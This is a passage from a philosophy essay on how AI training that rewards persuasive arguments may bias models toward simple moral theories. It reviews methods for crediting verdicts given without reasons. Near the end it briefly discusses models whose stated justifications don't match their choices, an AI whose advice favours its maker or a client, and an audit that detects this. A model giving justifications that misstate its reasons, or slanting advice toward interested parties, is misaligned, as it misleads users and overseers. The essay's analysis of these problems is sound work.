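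Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, thinks we should be suspicious of common moral intuitions much more generally, because evolution can explain where many of them come from. People tend to love their children more than their nephews and their nephews more than their cousins, and genes that produce such preferences are more likely to spread. Monkeys groom each other and may attack or scorn one that doesn't return the favour, so a sense of fairness could have grown out of such exchanges. If an intuition is just a leftover from evolutionary history, Singer argues, it isn't clear why it should count against a moral theory. Ross's duties to return favours and keep promises look vulnerable to this argument.

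The psychologist Joshua Greene, whose research Singer draws on, scanned people's brains while they considered trolley problems. Greene argues that people object to pushing the man largely because of an emotional reaction to close-up violence, while approving of the switch is more like calculation. Human ancestors could have evolved such a reaction to pushing, but not to using railway switches, which didn't exist. Greene and Singer both conclude that the reaction to pushing responds to something that doesn't matter morally. In a second article, *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, Singer (2005) argues that once we understand the role of heuristics in moral judgment, the standard complaint that utilitarianism clashes with our intuitions loses its force.

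Critics reply that a brain scan can't show that the difference between pushing someone and pulling a lever is morally irrelevant. People have to judge that, and their judgment is itself a moral intuition, as is the belief that everyone's good counts equally. As Greco notes, one way of arguing for utilitarianism starts from Singer's own case of a drowning child, whom nearly everyone thinks a passer-by must save. Evolution can also explain why people think suffering is bad, so if an evolutionary explanation were enough to discredit an intuition, it would discredit that belief too, and utilitarianism depends on it.

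A narrower version of the argument survives this reply. You can discount an intuition if you have specific evidence that something irrelevant produced it, and if your own premises would pass the same test. The experiments on the order of cases provide such evidence, but it doesn't favour the utilitarian. The order affected ratings of diverting the boxcar much more than ratings of pushing someone, so people's judgments were less stable in the case where many of them agree with the utilitarian.

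Some philosophers and psychologists defend moral intuitions as products of sophisticated learning, like a nurse's sense that a baby is ill. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* answers that even if this is true, philosophers who appeal to an intuition still need to give some reason for trusting it. We agree, but the demand applies to everybody. Singer also rejects reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and verdicts to each other until they agree. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* keeps that method and gives intuitions a modest role in it while defending a demanding form of consequentialism, so a defender of a simple theory needn't abandon intuitions altogether.

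### Reasons that other people can contest

A housing officer deciding whether each of 100 families qualifies for a home might get 90 decisions right without being able to explain how. A published points system might get only 85 right, but families could check their points and appeal. If appeals corrected 6 of the 15 mistakes without adding new ones, the system would end up with 91 correct decisions. Families could also appeal the officer's decisions, but they would have little to challenge because she can't explain her reasoning.

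The points system would still be defensible if appeals fixed fewer mistakes and the system stayed less accurate than the officer. A woman who is refused a home can find out that somebody recorded her income wrongly. Voters can object that illness earns too few points, and a court can check whether officials applied the same rules to everyone. If the officer decided, they would all have to trust the officer's judgment. People affected by a decision have an interest in being able to challenge it, and slightly greater accuracy doesn't remove that interest.

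None of this makes the points system more accurate about who needs a home. Speed limits are a similar case. "Drive at a speed that suits the conditions" is better advice than "never drive above 30 miles an hour", because 30 is too fast on ice. But a driver can know in advance what the limit allows, and a court can decide afterwards whether she kept to it. That is a good reason to put the number into law, but no reason to believe that it is what makes driving safe.

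Open argument can also help people find the truth, since readers may notice mistakes that the writer missed. Complex positions can benefit from this too. Ross published his list of duties with his reasons for each, which let Pickard-Cambridge find cases against it. Only the final weighing of duties can't be checked this way, but other people can still ask Ross to weigh similar cases and see whether he is consistent.

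### Whether moral truth is systematic

The overfitting argument holds only if a fairly simple curve underlies the scattered points. Ross doubted that this is true of ethics. He complained that utilitarianism oversimplifies our relations with other people, because it treats my neighbour only as somebody I might benefit. My neighbour may also be my creditor, my friend, or somebody I made a promise to. For Ross, a theory that leaves out these relations omits some of the facts, and its simplicity can't make up for that. Singer would answer that Ross is treating his convictions as facts.

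Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, gives a more general reason to expect ethics to be untidy. He begins with a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that there is a "relatively simple web of truth" in which all true things connect. If so, an AI could use the connections to fill gaps in its training data and to correct mistakes. For example, if you know that the only x in a three-by-three grid isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, you can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column.

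Queloz argues that truths about values are largely unlike this. His argument draws on value pluralism and has four steps:

1. There are several distinct values, and they don't all reduce to one, such as happiness.
2. Some of them conflict by their nature. Truthfulness and kindness, for example, would sometimes pull apart even if we had unlimited time and resources.
3. Many of them are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit or fixed ranking settles every conflict between them.
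4. So we shouldn't expect truths about values to form a system in which you can derive the missing ones from the rest.

Two contradictory beliefs about geography can't both be true, but in the deathbed case the promise and the better use of the property may both matter, and acting against either would leave something to regret. A developer who trained an AI to remove all such conflicts would erase part of what the AI was supposed to learn. Queloz also quotes the philosophers David Wiggins and Bernard Williams, who thought that looking for the "simplest theory" in ethics was close to meaningless. A simple equation in physics may describe a hidden order, but they saw no such order of value for a moral theory to describe.

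If Queloz is right, articulation bias is harder to correct than an ordinary gap in knowledge, because an AI that had stopped recognising some value couldn't recover it by reasoning from the values it still recognised. But the argument depends on pluralism, which utilitarians reject. Kantians may reject the argument too, since many of them think that real moral obligations never conflict.

Even a pluralist might think it goes too far. "The promise counts in favour of keeping it" and "the benefit counts in favour of breaking it" don't contradict each other, so plural values don't make moral truth inconsistent. They threaten our ability to derive one moral truth from another, but don't remove it entirely. Suppose an AI knows that 50 units of extra good wouldn't justify breaking a certain promise but 5,000 would. If nothing else about the case changes, it can infer that 40 wouldn't and that 6,000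 would, but it can't infer the answer for 500. Queloz himself stresses that incommensurable values can still be compared, and that people can have good reasons to put one first in a particular case. But those reasons depend on the details of the case, so the AI may not be able to infer much from them about the next one.

At 500 units, act utilitarianism gives a definite answer, while Ross's theory gives none until somebody has weighed the duties. A checker who rewards definite answers will prefer utilitarianism in exactly the cases where, if pluralists are right, a general theory has the least basis for an answer. This is the strongest reason we know of to think that simplicity could mislead us more in ethics than it does in science.

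Williamson's own view is compatible with this. He thinks much of philosophy deals with a human world too messy for laws without exceptions, and that philosophers should more often build simple models that are false but useful, as physicists do when they treat a planet as a single point. Powers suggests treating some moral theories the same way. Someone could then use a utilitarian model to compare two vaccination programmes while doubting what it implies about promises.

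Queloz also sees some value in systematic thought. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (Queloz, 2025) describes an old ideal of thought that is consistent, connected, comprehensive and based on few principles. An AI that changes its principles from one day to the next to suit the user falls short of this ideal. But Queloz argues that how systematic we should require an AI to be, and when, depends on why we want it to be systematic. In the examples above, an AI that allocates homes would need to be highly systematic, because the families need to predict and challenge its decisions, while one that helps somebody think about a promise to a dead friend would need to be less so.

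### Telling an earned advantage from a bias

A simple position earns an advantage when it succeeds at something that an equally short and well-argued false position would probably fail at. The definition of articulation bias as a gain beyond what the evidence justifies relies on this comparison. Nobody can make the comparison exactly in ethics, but parts of it can be checked.

Suppose training has made a model more utilitarian. You could first see whether it also moved the model toward a rival short rule, "never break a promise". If it did, the checker was probably rewarding brevity, since at most one of the two positions can be true.

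You could write down act utilitarianism, Ross's list of duties and a heavily patched theory, then collect careful people's verdicts on cases that nobody had used in arguing for any of them. Whoever applied Ross's list would have to do so before seeing the verdicts, since otherwise they could weigh the duties to fit. If the patched theory did much worse than it had on the old cases, that would count somewhat in favor of the simpler theories. If Ross's list did well, his extra duties would look less like overfitting. The people giving the verdicts could still share mistakes, so a utilitarian whose theory did badly could appeal to evidence that a particular intuition is unreliable, as long as utilitarian premises faced the same scrutiny.

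Whether a simple position deserves to win also depends on the question the model is answering. If a housing department asks which rule to adopt, families' ability to check a points system is a good reason to recommend it. But that is not a reason to tell the department that the points capture everything that matters about need.

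## Ways to train and consult AI that leave room for tacit judgment

Suppose an AI reaches the right verdict on the deathbed promise but can't write a good argument for it. A method of training or consulting AI leaves room for tacit judgment only if it would sometimes give credit for such a verdict. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several methods for getting good philosophy out of AI, mostly without articulation bias in mind, and these methods differ a good deal in how much room they leave.

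### Philosophers grade AIs, and those AIs grade the next

Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder" in which philosophers grade AIs and the improved AIs grade their successors. Graders score competence rather than agreement, except when an answer is so wrong (for example, that the Earth is flat) that something must have gone badly astray.

The rule against grading on agreement protects unpopular views, but it also rules out the most obvious way to credit a verdict given without an argument. A philosopher might read "keep the promise" and recognise it as right without being able to say why. Under the rule, she has to ignore that reaction and grade the reasoning, but the answer contains hardly any. The exception doesn't help, because neither answer to the deathbed case is anything like believing in a flat Earth.

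*MoReBench* (2025), a test of how models reason about 1,000 moral dilemmas, is the closest thing to a working first step. For the test, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about the dilemmas. To check whether the criteria favoured one conclusion, two groups of experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

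So philosophers can reward skill without taking sides, at least when an expert can defend each of the competing conclusions in about 500 words. The check didn't cover verdicts that nobody can defend in writing. About 76% of the criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations or setting out a clear and logical process, and a verdict given without reasons would fail nearly all of those.

On the second rung, the graders are AIs that scored well because philosophers admired their arguments, so they may value good arguments even more than the philosophers did. In the earlier example, ten gentle rounds of training raised utilitarianism's share of a model's answers to 76%. If each generation of graders cared a little more about tidy arguments, so that the gap between the two arguments' scores grew by 10% each round, the share would reach 91% after ten rounds.

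There is some evidence that an AI grader needn't overlook what human experts consider relevant. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models write criteria for *MoReBench* dilemmas, as philosophers had done. On 100 cases, the criteria from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' lists. In a separate comparison of 11 models, points found only in the models' lists outnumbered points found only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one.

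But small models did about as well. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered more of the philosophers' content (86%) than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although Llama's own answers to the dilemmas scored far lower. If a weak model can list the considerations as well as a strong one, skill in ethics must depend largely on something else, such as weighing them. Zhu and Lazar also stress that moral reasoning isn't a matter of listing as many considerations as possible. AI graders can also be too lenient, as the model that judged counterexamples in *The Counterexample Game* seemed to be.

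Bentham's Bulldog defends the ladder by pointing out that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, it is easier to see that the philosopher Derek Parfit's work is very good than to match it. This is a good answer to the worry that graders would soon be unable to judge the work, though Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the advantage might disappear at some level of skill.

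It is a weaker answer to articulation bias, because readers recognise Parfit's skill from what he wrote. A grader couldn't tell somebody with excellent judgment but no written work from somebody who was guessing. Bentham's Bulldog also hopes that a competent enough thinker can see which moral theories are true, just as somebody competent enough in biology can see that evolution is true. Very able AIs might then see that Ross was right about the promise, if he was. But the ladder would still give them a higher grade for a better-written case, whichever side it supported.

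### Testing rules of reasoning where the answers are known

According to Bentham's Bulldog, Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, proposes that developers train several AIs to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to forming beliefs. One AI might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data less closely. Researchers would find out which AI gets the most answers right in fields like mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask that one about philosophy, so the choice of AI wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of an argument.

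In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Shulman explained how this might work. Developers already train models to follow rules written in ordinary language, using another model to judge which answer follows a rule better. Researchers could measure how each rule affects accuracy, much as scientists have done with their own methods. Shulman's example is the Registered Report, in which a journal commits to publishing a study before anyone knows the results. Such studies seem to replicate about as well as they should, whereas only around half of ordinary studies in some leading journals replicate.

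This plan can reward a correct judgment that comes without an argument, because answers are graded against a key, whatever the reasons behind them. An AI that could tell a baby was falling ill, as the intensive care nurses could, would get full marks without explaining how it knew. So in principle, the plan could measure how much weight unexplained intuition deserves.

However, the result depends on which questions the researchers choose. Suppose they use only questions where intuition and the best written argument disagree. In this invented example, the argument is right 70% of the time in economic forecasting, while intuition is right 65% of the time in spotting early signs of illness. Here is how three AIs would do on 400 such questions.

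| What the AI follows | 300 forecasts and 100 patients | 100 forecasts and 300 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Always the argument | 245 right | 175 right |
| Always the intuition | 155 right | 225 right |
| The argument for forecasts, the intuition for patients | 275 right | 265 right |

The AI that always follows arguments does better than the one that always follows intuition when most of the cases are forecasts, and worse when most are patients. The third AI does best in both situations because it has learned where intuition works. Before anyone could rely on it for ethics, it would need to know whether ethics is more like forecasting or nursing. It might learn the conditions for reliable intuition that Kahneman and Klein identified, which are regular cues and good feedback. Moral judgment gets little feedback, so this AI might conclude that it should distrust Ross's verdict.

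Bentham's Bulldog raises a related objection himself. Success in fields where answers can be checked may mostly come from finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. If so, the plan would select an AI that favors simple theories too strongly for ethics, and its good record in other fields would make the mistake harder to notice. He still thinks the plan is arguably the most promising one.

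Shulman wants the set of rules to be as small and simple as possible, because a long enough list could include the desired answer to every question. Short rules needn't lead to a simple moral theory, since "give great weight to the verdicts of experienced people" is a short rule. But somebody also has to check whether the AI followed the rules, and it is much easier to check that a conclusion follows from its premises than to check that an AI gave a promise the right weight. So rules that a checker can enforce would have an advantage over rules that call for judgment.

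Nobody appears to have tried the whole plan. The evidence on a narrower question, whether skill in checkable fields carries over to other work, is discouraging. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning and found that most of the ones that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other fields. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried over more than models trained on worked examples. None of the other fields was philosophy, though, and the models are now old. In *MoReBench*, models' results on existing tests of mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning did not predict their scores for moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar found that faults in the philosophers' criteria had lowered many of the moral scores, so the true relationship could be stronger.

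Training on checkable questions might make a model worse at philosophy. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* points out that this training usually gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer, so the model learns to guess. It may then give a definite answer when the best reply is "it depends" or "the question is confused". This habit could favour utilitarianism, because a utilitarian calculation always produces a definite answer. The essay's author knows of no test comparing a model's philosophical ability before and after such training.

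Questions closer to philosophy would be a better guide. The scored decision theory questions in the Conceptual Reasoning Index are one candidate, but Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 already gets 98% of them right, which leaves little room to tell a good constitution from a better one. Developers could also include moral questions on which nearly everyone is confident, such as whether pointless cruelty is wrong. An answer key with verdicts and no arguments would suit tacit judgment, but almost any sensible constitution would pass.

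Shulman suggests harder tests, such as whether an AI that knows only what people knew in 1900 could anticipate quantum mechanics. He acknowledges that history offers few independent tests. If researchers adjust the AI on questions about quantum mechanics, for example, they also give it a hint about nuclear weapons.

### Learning from people who decide well in practice

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, describes philosophy partly as a way of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. His main example is manipulation. A very capable AI might know that a person will give opposite answers depending on how it explains a choice. It can't just ask the person which explanation would be manipulative, because how it phrases that question could also determine the answer.

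Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to become capable of the philosophy people would endorse on reflection, but he is more worried about whether they will be disposed to do it. Getting them to do it is much like getting good work from them on other conceptual questions, though he gives two reasons it might be harder.

- Forecasting and safety analysis may have methods that any intelligent species would arrive at, because some ways of reasoning lead to better predictions. Ethics may depend more on how humans happen to think. Teaching it could be less like teaching mathematics and more like bringing somebody up in a culture. Carlsmith isn't sure exactly why this would make training harder, but suggests that an AI might be less likely to pick up the right method from its other training.
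- Other conceptual fields offer indirect ways to check people's work. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2040, but anyone can score the same forecaster's older predictions. Philosophy, and especially ethics, never provides feedback like this. People can see where opinion converges, but they can't confirm that the shared opinion is right.

The second reason is also a problem for Shulman's plan, because it means nobody can check whether rules that worked on forecasts also work on promises.

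Carlsmith suggests, among other things, training AIs on outstanding examples of human philosophical reasoning. He is more interested in examples from practice, where someone has to apply a principle to a new case they actually face, than in the broad theoretical arguments that fill most academic papers. Journals publish what authors can argue for at length, so a model that learned ethics mainly from journals would see few good verdicts given without an argument.

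An AI that learns by imitation can give weight to judgments that come without stated reasons. Suppose a hospital ethics adviser has handled 300 disputes between families and doctors. She recorded the facts and her decision each time, but only sometimes her reasons. A model trained to predict her decisions is rewarded for matching them whether or not she explained them. It could learn how she weighs a promise against a benefit, even if neither she nor the model could put this into words.

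A model trained to copy an adviser's decisions would learn her mistakes too, including any sensitivity to the order in which she heard the facts. The developer also has to decide whose decisions to copy. If a committee chose advisers because they explained themselves well at interview, that would reintroduce articulation bias. The developer could instead ask colleagues who had watched the advisers work, but that might favor popular advisers over wise ones.

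Carlsmith also recommends studying how models generalise when they do philosophy. Researchers could, for instance, let an AI reflect on its own moral views in a contained setting and see which views it ends up with. They could test the adviser's model in a similar way, by training it on disputes about medical treatment, then asking it about promises and inheritances and comparing its verdicts with hers. If it matched her on medical disputes but followed some crude rule on the other cases, it would not have learned her judgment.

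His last relevant suggestion is to inspect how an AI reaches its answer as well as the answer itself. Unlike grading, this could give researchers some grounds for taking a verdict seriously without a written argument, for example if they could see inside the model that the verdict depended on the promise and not on the heir's name.

That kind of inspection is at an early stage. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) looks for patterns inside a model that correspond to different moral frameworks. Earlier work in the same series found that a simple statistical tool could use a model's internal activity to distinguish moral from neutral content, starting from the earliest layer. But a model can represent a distinction and still apply it badly, so researchers are still some way from seeing whether a model has weighed two duties well.

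### Asking for the verdict and the argument separately

People who consult an AI can also ask it to rate its confidence in a verdict separately from the strength of its argument. Asked about the deathbed promise, it might say that it is 70% confident you should keep the promise, and that the best argument it can write for this is weak. A checker who scored only the argument would mark this answer down, but a user would see that the AI is more confident than its argument alone would justify, and could decide how much to trust the verdict.

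*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models on moral dilemmas and found that they overwhelmingly justified their choices in the language of the highest stages of moral development, regardless of model size or prompt wording. In some of the models, these justifications didn't match the choices they accompanied. A polished argument therefore isn't a reliable guide to what a model would decide, which is a reason to record the decision separately.

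A confidence level without an argument can also be checked in some ways. The consistency test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which scores models on 567 constraints, uses only probabilities and preferences. It would catch an AI that was 70% confident that you should keep the deathbed promise, but 80% confident that you should keep it and that the heir's ignorance makes no difference. Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a good sign that people shouldn't trust a model's reasoning on those questions by default. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the reasoning can be trusted, because consistent opinions can still be wrong.

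Users can also ask the same question in two fresh conversations, requesting only a verdict in the first and reasons followed by a verdict in the second. If the AI says "keep the promise" in the first and "break it" in the second, and it gives stable answers when the same question is repeated word for word, the request for reasons probably caused the change. The comparison doesn't show which verdict is better. The AI may have dropped a good judgment because it couldn't defend it, or it may have noticed a mistake while writing out its reasons.

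Reasoning usually helps on questions whose answers researchers can check. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that, on a standard test of judging other models' answers, small models that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate than those that didn't. Reasoning also helped somewhat in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*. Preferring an AI's first reaction as a general policy would therefore be a mistake.

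Thinking a question through is different from defending an answer to someone. An AI can reason at length in private and commit to a verdict before it writes anything for a reader. This keeps most of the benefit of reasoning, and the AI doesn't have to choose its verdict based on how well it can defend it. Kim and Lee did something similar in arithmetic when they finalized one model's solutions before training another to explain them.

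None of these ways of asking can undo a bias that training has already produced. After months of being rewarded for convincing arguments, a model may give a different verdict even when nobody asks for its reasons. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* recommends that companies keep copies of a model from before and after each major kind of training. A user who could put the deathbed case to both copies would at least learn whether the verdict had changed.

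### Trusting a verdict without reasons

When these methods succeed, they all produce verdicts without reasons. Such verdicts are hard to contest, like the housing officer's decisions, and they make it easier for whoever controls the AI to abuse it. Shulman imagines asking ChatGPT how the government should regulate OpenAI, the company that makes it, and getting a recommendation that suits the company. If the recommendation came as a bare verdict with a confidence of 70%, a critic could only accept or reject it.

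The philosopher David Manley made a similar objection in his judge's comments, published in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. One entrant had described wisdom as partly illegible. Manley asked whether anybody should want to build systems whose apparently deep insights people trust despite the lack of transparent reasoning. He thinks wisdom requires reasoning that others can follow, even when it relies on something they can't. For example, someone who makes arrows the way their ancestors did may not know why each step works. They are wise to copy the method if they know that generations of successful arrow-makers refined it and that they themselves are unlikely to do better from scratch.

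Manley's example suggests a compromise for AI, in which the AI gives no reasons for its verdict but somebody gives legible reasons for trusting the AI. A hospital can give such reasons for trusting a nurse's hunch if it has counted how often her hunches were right. An AI's moral verdicts can't have that kind of record. The best available substitutes are probably the AI's consistency, its record on related questions with known answers, and evidence that it isn't favouring anyone.

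Users can test an AI for favouritism without seeing its reasons. Shulman would like AIs to follow certain rules of good reasoning, including considering what they would say if the interested parties changed places. Suppose a company that runs an AI adviser has a client with an interest in a promise like the one in the deathbed case. An auditor could write 100 such cases, each in two versions. In one version the client is the heir named in the promise, and in the other the client is the person who would make better use of the property. An impartial AI should give the same advice in both, so the client should win one version and lose the other. If the client won both versions of 15 cases and lost both versions of only 2, the auditor would have good evidence of bias, even if no single verdict looked wrong.

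The audit would miss any error the AI makes in the same way for everyone. For example, an AI that always gave promises too little weight, or always too much, would pass.
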